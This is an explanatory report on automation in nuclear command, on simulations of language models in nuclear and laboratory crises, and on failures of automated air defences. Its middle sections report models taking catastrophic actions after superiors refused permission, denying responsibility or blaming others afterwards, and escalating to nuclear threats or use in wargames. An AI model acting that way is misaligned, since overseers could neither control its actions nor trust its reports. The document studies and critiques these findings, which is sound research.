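Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that the United States might need an automatic system of its own. They expected hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles to leave the president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. A hypersonic cruise missile might reach its target in six minutes. They considered three other remedies but thought each had serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent, or place missiles close to its opponents so that they had equally little time and an incentive to negotiate.

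Under the fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. AI would then detect an attack, work out which of the approved responses fitted it and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that this went well beyond Perimeter, because the machine would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming weapons. They also accepted that AI often fails and that it could not learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program can learn the board game Go. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. That summary is blunt but mostly fair, since the president would choose the responses but would not judge whether an attack was real.

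The most detailed reply, *Whither Skynet?* by the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019), disputed the claim that warning time was shrinking. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle manoeuvres in flight, which makes its target hard to predict, but it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long route and so gives leaders more time. Russia's nuclear torpedo threatens ports and coastal cities, but it could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, which is far inland. O'Brien accepted that cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could threaten Washington with little warning, but he pointed out that this danger had existed for decades and that planners had responded by spreading leaders across several sites.

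O'Brien also doubted that software could handle the information available in a crisis. An opponent would feed false data to American sensors beforehand and might destroy some of them once fighting began. Unlike a Go program, which always has the position of every piece, a nuclear command system might be unable to determine whether a sensor had gone quiet because of an attack or a fault. O'Brien wanted AI to help people decide, never to make the decision itself, and he supported using it to help analysts connect scattered intelligence. In 1962 the United States photographed a Soviet ship at a base known for storing nuclear warheads and later in Cuba, but analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended.

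Lowther and McGiffin returned to the proposal five years later with a more cautious design. In manual mode, the software would speed up warning and show the president whichever of his prepared responses best matched the attack. The president could switch on automatic mode during a crisis and announce this to the opponent, and the software would then authorise the matching response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

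This rule would catch some errors, but probably not false data that reached every algorithm, as in NORAD's 1979 false alarm. The rule also weakens the promise of certain retaliation, because if one algorithm's result differed from the others, the decision would return to people, who would then have even less time to make it.

The authors also complain that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear command exercises, which is harder to dismiss. A president who had thought through likely attacks in peacetime might well decide better under pressure. But that benefit comes from the preparation, which the government could arrange without building an automatic mode.

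### Whether automatic retaliation buys time

The best argument for a dead hand is that, by making retaliation certain, it lets leaders wait to see whether a warning of attack is true. A leader who expects to die in the first strike, and fears that nobody will retaliate, has a strong reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives. Yarynich defended Perimeter on these grounds. Lowther and McGiffin also suggest that the system gave Soviet leaders confidence that they could ride out a first strike.

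This argument depends on what triggers the system. Perimeter, as Hoffman and Yarynich describe it, activates only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. A false satellite warning caused by sunlight would not be enough to activate it. The American proposal would respond to incoming weapons before they landed. This would remove the delay that makes Perimeter useful, and a sufficiently convincing false alarm could start a war without any human decision to do so.

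Even a system that waits for explosions could make a mistake. A nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb could cause a real explosion while a conventional attack, sabotage or a technical fault cut communications. Both signs would then be present without a US nuclear attack. RAND lists three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear conflict: a false indication by the dead hand, false alarms in early warning, and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

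The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. Let *a* be the chance that leaders launch by mistake during a crisis when they have no automatic system, *b* the chance when they have one, and *m* the chance that the automatic system causes a mistaken launch. If all three are small, the system lowers the total risk only if:

*m* < *a* − *b*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders without a dead hand would launch by mistake in 1 crisis in 1,000, and that having one halves this to 1 in 2,000. The dead hand then lowers the total risk only if it launches by mistake in fewer than 1 crisis in 2,000. If it does so in 1 in 1,500, it is more reliable than the leaders were without it, but the total risk still rises to about 1.2 in 1,000, because its errors add to the mistakes that leaders still make. Comparing the reliability of the machine and the leaders is therefore not enough to show whether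 a dead hand reduces the risk.

Nobody knows the real values of *a* and *b*, but history gives some reason to doubt that *b* is much smaller. Blair notes that the Soviet Union also adopted a launch-on-warning policy, so its leaders did not treat Perimeter as a substitute for a fast launch. Perimeter had been in service for about ten years when the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 led Yeltsin's staff to activate his nuclear briefcase. Perimeter may still have made leaders calmer in ways that left no record.

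Secrecy limits the other supposed benefit, deterrence, because an opponent cannot take account of a system it does not know about. Perimeter became publicly known only in 1993, about eight years after the earlier of the dates given for its entry into service, though American officials may have learned of it sooner. Publicity also carries a risk, because other states may then assume the worst. Participants at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) worried that states might wrongly believe an opponent had connected early warning directly to automatic launch, and escalate as a result.

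The case for a dead hand is also weaker for a country that has other ways to retaliate. American submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so a president can already choose to wait. O'Brien suggests giving submarine captains a sealed letter with instructions in case the government is destroyed, or restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft so it can stay up longer. Either measure would make leaders more confident that retaliation was possible, without giving a machine the power to launch.

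### The loss of contact with 50 missiles

A dead hand system treats a loss of communication as a sign of attack. Equipment faults can also cause such a loss, as one did in Wyoming in 2010.

Early on 23 October, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base lost normal communication with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the country's total. Five underground launch centres controlled the missiles and regularly sent electronic queries to check the condition of each one. The queries got out of sync and jammed the network, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. One officer told a remote command centre that the crew had "no idea what's happening right now", according to VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*.

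The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. They moved control of all 50 missiles to one launch centre, then brought most of the other centres back. Security teams spent several hours checking every missile site with cameras, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), an account by the military's own press service. The Air Force denied early reports that a power failure was to blame.

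Investigators traced the fault to a replacement circuit card left an eighth of an inch short of fully seated. The same problem had occurred in 1998. Investigators then suggested laying a straightedge across the cards to check that they were level, but according to the Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*, the Air Force never carried out some of their recommendations. The 2010 investigators thought the straightedge might have prevented the outage.

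The fault reduced the crews' ability to monitor and command their missiles from the ground. Some alarms that warn of intruders or interference with a warhead also went offline, according to press reports collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010). Officials said that an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles on the president's orders, and that there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch. Blair disputed this last claim in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, arguing that the crews had temporarily lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch attempt. He called this a remote, worst-case scenario. Someone would have had to make an attempt during the fault and get past the other safeguards, and no evidence has emerged that anyone tried.

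The outage removed one layer of protection but did not bring a launch close. The missiles did nothing when they lost contact with their crews, as a fail-safe design should ensure. Losing contact with a whole squadron was also unusual. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that John Noonan, a former missile officer, told a panel he had seen a single missile lose contact only three or four times in 300 shifts. He considered the outage a serious reliability problem. One misplaced card had affected all five launch centres, which were supposed to back each other up.

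### AI in American, Russian and Chinese nuclear command

The American command system is large and old, which limits how quickly AI can be added to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the system comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and that maintaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought that much of the command system was not modern enough to run AI in operations. The workshop's summary describes the United States as "likely exploring" machine learning for parts of the system but leaves unclear whether officials are considering generative AI.

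Most public statements by American officers describe what they would like AI to do. At a 2025 conference covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman proposed using AI to find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs and spot trends in cybersecurity. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, wanted help with planning so that he could answer in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours if a president asked for an option that was not in the prepared plans.

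Participants at the workshop rated maintenance as low risk, and planning, targeting and decision support as higher. An engineer would normally have time to check a bad maintenance forecast. A planning tool could affect a nuclear decision much more directly, because the president would choose from options it helped to produce and have little time to ask what it had left out.

The risk of automating message routing is harder to classify. Authentication should still stop a forged order, but a routing error could delay a real one, including an order to stop. Neuman said a human operator could not work out the safest path among so many signals, so AI would have to do it. He also wanted a human in the loop to make sure the data were right. The operator could check that the message was correct but, by Neuman's own account, could not judge whether the AI had chosen a good route.

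All the officers on the panel who addressed the point said that a person would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 is a related statement of policy by Congress that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of communications from command authorities and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision. It covers more of the launch process than a promise about the president's decision alone. But it does not specify which tools are acceptable or how to test them, and the workshop's participants knew of no agreed American guidance that did.

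Much less is public about Russia. Yesin spoke about automation in Perimeter but did not say whether it uses machine learning. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes more conventional ways to keep control during an attack, such as activating reserve command centres and deploying mobile relay stations when readiness rises. The workshop heard from two academic experts about China, but its published findings name no AI tool in use in Chinese nuclear command. Participants mainly discussed whether anything China did should change American choices.

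None of the three governments has published a list of the AI tools in its nuclear command system, their error rates or the points at which a person can reject their output. Outsiders can therefore compare officials' promises but cannot check how much of the work behind a launch decision is already done by software.

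## How language models choose in simulated nuclear and laboratory crises

There is no public record of a language model advising a leader in a nuclear crisis, so researchers use simulations to study how one might behave. They give a model a role, a situation and a list of actions, then record how often it chooses each action over many runs. These rates depend on the prompt, the list of actions and the rules of the game as well as the model. These details differ widely between studies, so a headline figure means little without them.

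### Eight invented countries

An early wargame set the pattern for later work, although its models are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight AI agents govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with the same model controlling all eight in each run. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The agents picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model summarised the consequences each day. Runs began with an invasion, a cyber-attack or no conflict.

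All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even in the runs that began peacefully. The agents tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used a nuclear weapon. Escalation was often sudden and hard for the researchers to predict. Some agents cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first to justify their choices. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The concern is therefore mainly about rare extremes.

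The researchers cautioned that their prompts probably affected the results. The design of the game may matter too, because computer-run wargames escalated before language models existed. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, which found more nuclear use in wargames that relied heavily on computers. Emery suspected that the programs left out non-material considerations, such as the moral weight of using nuclear weapons.

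### One catastrophic action

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested single agents under much heavier pressure. The agent worked for an invented republic and chose one action per round for up to 30 rounds. It had to resist an invasion in one war scenario and extend the republic's power by force in the other. It could survey the enemy, send messages, analyse tactics or use one of four weapons. Only a nuclear strike counted as catastrophic.

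The agent had full authority to launch, but its instructions encouraged it to consult its superiors when in doubt. If it asked permission for the nuclear strike, they always refused. A second language model described the effect of each action, and in each round it had a 75% chance of being required to report a bad outcome. The researchers also told this second model that the agent could never win without the nuclear strike, and instructed the model not to reveal this. The agent therefore saw its permitted options fail repeatedly.

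In two further scenarios, set in a laboratory, the agent managed a national genetics programme, either to win international awards or to stop a plague. Its catastrophic action was "Human Gene Editing in Vivo" (changing the genes of living people), which the prompt described as highly effective but irreversible, with a risk of fatal mutations and mass casualties. The agent did not control ventilation, doors or alarms. The prompt listed the accidental release of engineered pathogens as a risk of the option to develop microbial vaccines, but the researchers did not count that option as catastrophic. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether a model would keep a pathogen inside a laboratory.

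The researchers ran 12 models 100 times in each of the four scenarios. Models that took the catastrophic action in a scenario did so in 13% to 99% of runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always refused in the war scenarios but did choose gene editing in the laboratory, so its restraint over nuclear weapons did not extend to a different kind of harm.

Better reasoning did not reliably make the models safer. Among ordinary models, those with higher scores on a reasoning test took the catastrophic action less often. But models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1, took it unusually often despite their strong scores. Models with better reasoning were also more likely to go ahead after a superior had refused permission.

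Another 9,600 or so simulations, bringing the total to 14,400, tested what agents said afterwards. An agent that had acted without asking permission learned that its superior wanted to know who was responsible, and that a confession would bring a blockade or trade embargo on its country. On average, agents avoided confessing in 20% to 54% of cases, depending on the scenario, and often blamed someone else. A reply of "no information" counted as deception, which is a broad definition.

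In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to get permission before taking the catastrophic action, then never granted it. GPT-4o still took the action in up to 10 of 1,000 runs, depending on the scenario. The rule removed most of the danger, but even a 1% chance of an unauthorised nuclear strike would be far too high. They suggest giving the agent no working connection to the weapon, though only real incidents can show whether such isolation works.

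The high rates in the main test are harder to interpret because each run gave the agent up to 30 chances to take the catastrophic action. If the risk were the same in every round, a rate of 13% per run would mean about 0.5% per round, and 99% would mean about 14%. In further tests, GPT-4o took the action more often when more rounds went badly or when the prompt described the action as more effective, and less often when the prompt described worse consequences or when it had the option to stop making decisions altogether. The study shows that models can take catastrophic action when everything else fails, but not how often they would do so in a real war.

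The 12 models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Later studies used newer models but different tests, so it is unclear whether these rates have fallen.

### Crisis games against an opponent

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, added an opponent that could respond. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another or against copies of themselves. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The crises included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a threat to overthrow the government.

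Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with one that was one to three levels higher. Only the side that made the move was told it was unintended.

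At least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Reached battlefield nuclear use | Reached threats against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These are shares of the 14 times each model led a state, and they average about 76% for battlefield use. That may be why Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts the figure at about 75% of games. The article also notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

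The 95% figure may overstate deliberate nuclear use. Payne counted every move at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher levels are threats to destroy cities, not attacks. The count also includes moves that the program raised to a higher level at random to simulate accidents, which happened in 86% of games. Jacobs presented these accidents as the models' own choices in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*. In both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, the model had chosen a lower level and an accident raised it. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

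GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In open-ended games it was the most restrained model, reaching the nuclear-use level in only 17% of them and losing all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. A developer who tested it only without deadlines could have concluded that it was safe. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, including the threat of a first strike and the overthrow of the government, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

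Payne suggests that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a firm prohibition, but he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The models' written reasoning, about 780,000 words in total, doesn't settle the question either. Payne made the models assess the situation before choosing an action, but the assessment may not have determined the choice. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

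Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes, and after 18% of those that reached battlefield nuclear use. Models de-escalated only by using less force, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The rules of the game may explain much of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A side could also win outright by launching all-out war, unless its opponent did the same on the same turn. Real deterrence depends on fear of later retaliation, which this scoring largely leaves out. Payne hid the numerical levels from the models, but they had access to the results of earlier turns and might have learned that escalation was rewarded.

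The prompts also encouraged escalation. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in a scenario where it was told that the enemy was about to strike and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Other prompts included warnings that backing down would invite challenges around the world or cause allies to defect.

However, the rules and prompts cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. In the alliance scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for the full 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Payne also had each model play both sides, and its distinctive style persisted.

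### The same question five times

The largest study used single questions instead. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Seventy-six were about escalation in a crisis, and the rest covered arms control, whether to seek nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another state seeks them. The researchers varied the country making the decision and the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, which gave about 380,000 responses.

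In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five actions: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

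Answers often changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of prompts, and those prompts produced 78% of its nuclear answers. Two officials who each asked DeepSeek the same one of these questions might get different advice on whether to make a nuclear threat.

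Some variation is normal, because the models ran on a setting that allows randomness and the options were shuffled each time. But under the same settings, the five runs agreed 99% of the time on questions about whether to seek nuclear weapons. The instability therefore depends heavily on the question, and the models were least consistent when the options included going to war.

Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five runs agreeing on 72% of prompts, but it was not always restrained. It recommended no escalation in 58% of answers, more than any other model, yet it also recommended nuclear use most often. A model's answers on one subject were a poor predictor of its answers on another. Gemini and GLM both refused to cooperate in about 70% of arms control answers, but only GLM was among the most forceful models in a crisis.

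The country making the decision had a larger effect than added pressure. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. To add pressure, the researchers included sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. This significantly increased the nuclear share for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

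Jensen and colleagues cite work by Shrivastava and others in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. They also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. The benchmark used only English prompts, so its rates might not hold for prompts in Chinese or Russian.

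Fixed options may also distort the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. In those responses, they usually combined existing options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Real advisers often make such suggestions, but the main test did not allow them.

### Why the results differ

Payne found battlefield nuclear use in almost every game, whereas fewer than 2% of answers in the benchmark recommended nuclear use. Differences between models cannot fully explain this gap, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear-use level in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its benchmark answers.

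| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Answer one multiple-choice question |
| Opponent | Another model that responds | None |
| Countries | Two invented nuclear powers | Nine real nuclear-armed states |
| Reward for escalating | Territory, and possibly victory | None |
| What counts as one case | A whole game | A single answer |
| Nuclear use | 95% of games | Under 2% of escalation answers |

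Part of the gap comes from counting whole games instead of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. Suppose each decision carried the same independent chance *p* of nuclear use. The chance that a game would include at least one nuclear use is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)³¹

The result is about 27% if *p* is 1% and about 45% if *p* is 1.9%, the highest rate in the benchmark. A small risk per decision can therefore add up to a large risk over a long crisis, but at these rates the accumulation alone does not reach 95%.

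Having an opponent probably explains more of the gap. In a game, one side's escalation changes the situation the other faces, and models in Payne's games seldom backed down. The benchmark describes a crisis at one moment and requires one recommendation, so a model never has to respond to the consequences of its advice. Payne's scoring gave models another reason to escalate. Pressure in the wording alone seems less important, because the extra sentences in the benchmark raised the nuclear share by at most 8 percentage points, although Payne's prompts were longer and more insistent.

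In both studies, models readily made nuclear threats but rarely chose the most extreme option available. Neither figure is a model's true rate of nuclear use. The benchmark is closer to an official asking for one recommendation, while Payne's games are closer to a system advising throughout a crisis, though a real adviser would not be scored on territory.

A study that varied one feature at a time would make it easier to choose between these explanations. For example, a researcher could run Payne's game without the scoring, or add an opponent to the benchmark's scenarios. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes another wargame with AI players, about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, and concludes that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from.

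### What role-play can show

A common objection is that these experiments show how models play a role rather than how a deployed system would behave. A model trained on Cold War strategy books and thrillers may continue the story in its prompt. Xu insisted in the prompts that the situation was real, but also described an AI called Sentinal defending the Republic of Solaris, which sounds like fiction. A military planning tool would have different instructions, documents and tasks. Jensen and colleagues accept this point and say that any such system needs separate testing.

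The lack of a human comparison is an equally serious problem. Payne calls his rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but history contains few nuclear crises, and human players might also have escalated under his rules. The benchmark also lacks human answers. In one study that did compare the two, Max Lamparth and others gave models and national security experts the same US–China wargame. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', but they also changed with the details of the scenario. This is some evidence that models are more willing to escalate, but the game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show that they are more willing to use nuclear weapons.

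The main reply is that a model could affect a nuclear decision without authority to launch, for example through the planning tools that American officers want. Tong Zhao of Princeton University told Jacobs that major powers already use AI in wargames, but that it is unclear how far they use it in real military decisions. He expects planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is very short. GPT-5.2 was least restrained in the deadline games, and leaders might most want its help under that kind of time pressure.

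This reply gives a good reason to study the models, but it does not show that the rates from the simulations apply to real advice. Payne's games do not establish that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in 95% of crises. The benchmark also does not establish that a model's advice would make nuclear threats more common, because human staff might suggest them just as often.

Some of the other findings depend less on the role-play. Several models were restrained in one setting but not in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed between war and the laboratory, GPT-5.2 between open-ended games and those with deadlines, and Gemini between arms control and crises. These comparisons are within a single model, so they do not require a human baseline. They suggest that a government buying a tool for one kind of crisis cannot rely on the model's general safety record or on a test of another kind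 of crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* goes further, saying that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model would cause catastrophic escalation in military use.

Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the benchmark's scenarios, which would provide the missing comparison between models and people. They also want to study people working with a model over several exchanges. This second study would be more informative, because the effect of bad advice also depends on whether people accept it.

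## Errors in automated air defence, drones and targeting

Armed forces have used automated conventional weapons in combat for decades, so there are real failures to study as well as simulations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, lists several weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves under set conditions, including the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on American warships, the land-based Patriot missile system, and the Harpy drone.

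### One engagement, step by step

People and machines share the work in a Patriot battery. A radar detects and identifies targets, and a computer at the control station then manages the launch, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The missile flies towards a calculated interception point and uses its own radar as it gets close. MIT Technology Review reports that the crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen.

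| Step | In a Patriot battery | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar finds an object and tracks it | The radar misses it or puts it in the wrong place |
| Classification | Software compares its flight with stored profiles and asks for an identification code | A friendly aircraft fits the profile of a missile |
| Target choice | The screen shows a threat, and the crew or the software picks it | The crew accepts a wrong label |
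| Release | The crew fires, or lets the software fire | Nobody has time to check |
| Chance to abort | The battery can send the missile new data in flight | The correction comes too late |

The identification code is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radio signal triggers an identifying reply from a device on the aircraft. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is only weak evidence of an enemy, because the device may be broken or the aircraft may be civilian.

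Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, says it has automated operations with "man-in-the-loop (human) override", but a crew that can only override the system is on the loop rather than in it.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed. Its data showed the airliner climbing the whole time, but the crew told the captain that it was descending towards the ship.

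The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. It had taken off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A crew member checking IFF replies saw a military code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner never sent it. He had selected the airliner on his console soon after take-off, but the equipment did not follow a moving target automatically, and he left it receiving signals from near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far.

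The second mistake was an operator's claim that the airliner was descending. He began reporting this when it was about 15 nautical miles away, though his display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also thought he might have mistaken the range on his display, which was falling, for the altitude. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the reports without checking his own display. The large screens the captain used could not show altitude in real time.

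The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he turned down his adviser's request to fire, partly because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals expected of a fighter.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had settled the matter, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still heading for the ship during a battle and not answering warnings. The investigators found no negligence by American personnel and said that Iran shared responsibility. But the American military was investigating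 itself, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* pointed out that at least one other American ship nearby had interpreted the same information correctly.

Crowe recommended looking at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that such design flaws often come from the way armed forces buy software. If operators can comment only during final testing, it is too late to change the basic design, and the display is often confusing. The listening equipment that stayed behind and the missing altitude both fit this explanation. Better displays would probably have helped, but the crew would still have been expecting an attack.

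### Patriot in 2003

The Vincennes crew misread correct data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews showed automation bias by accepting wrong conclusions from their computers.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how several faults combined:

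- The computer's rules for recognising these missiles covered the many types available worldwide. They were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land fitted them.
- The Tornado's IFF did not reply. Its power supply had probably failed without any warning in the cockpit.
- The battery could have asked for a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded that code into its equipment.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

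The crew had about one minute to decide and followed the rules for self-defence. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had put less effort into teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Patriot was involved in two other friendly-fire incidents in that war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. In one, a battery shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot after the system classified the plane as a ballistic missile. In the other, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the battery had mistakenly tracked the pilot's aircraft first.

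The board identified three general weaknesses. The main encrypted form of IFF worked very poorly, as many training exercises had shown. Air-defence systems shared far less information than commanders assumed. The Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic. Such rules suit a heavy missile attack, but they were a poor match for this war, in which there were nine engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by allied aircraft.

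As with nuclear early warning, even a low error rate matters when real attacks are rare. Patriot batteries fired at two allied aircraft, about one for every 20,000 allied flights. Because they fired at only nine enemy missiles, nearly one in five of their targets was friendly.

The board still called the Patriot a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. It recommended giving operators more control, though this could slow the defence in a larger attack.

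Software faults can also stop a defence from firing when it should. In 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. GAO traced the failure to the system's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but it stored the number 0.1 with a tiny rounding error of about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous running it had counted 3.6 million tenths, so its time was wrong by:

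3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. Israeli users had already reported the drift, and corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

### The South African gun accident

The official findings on a 2007 accident in South Africa do not support the claim that a robot gun autonomously fired on its crew, though writers on autonomous weapons sometimes describe it that way.

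On 12 October 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns were firing at ground targets during an exercise at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), a statement to parliament, defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota said the guns were in manual mode, in which crews aim the barrels and clamp them in place. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within set limits. The gun at the end of the row stopped working, and technicians repaired it. When it fired again, it swung left and shot along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

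A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Part of the connection between a lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. The board found broken pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. It also found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it.

*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the board and the police had ruled out software and human negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology executive whom Engelbrecht interviewed, disagreed about negligence. He believed nobody had fitted the end-stops, physical barriers that keep a gun from turning too far. An opposition politician later called for the release of the full report and raised a similar question about safety pins, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*.

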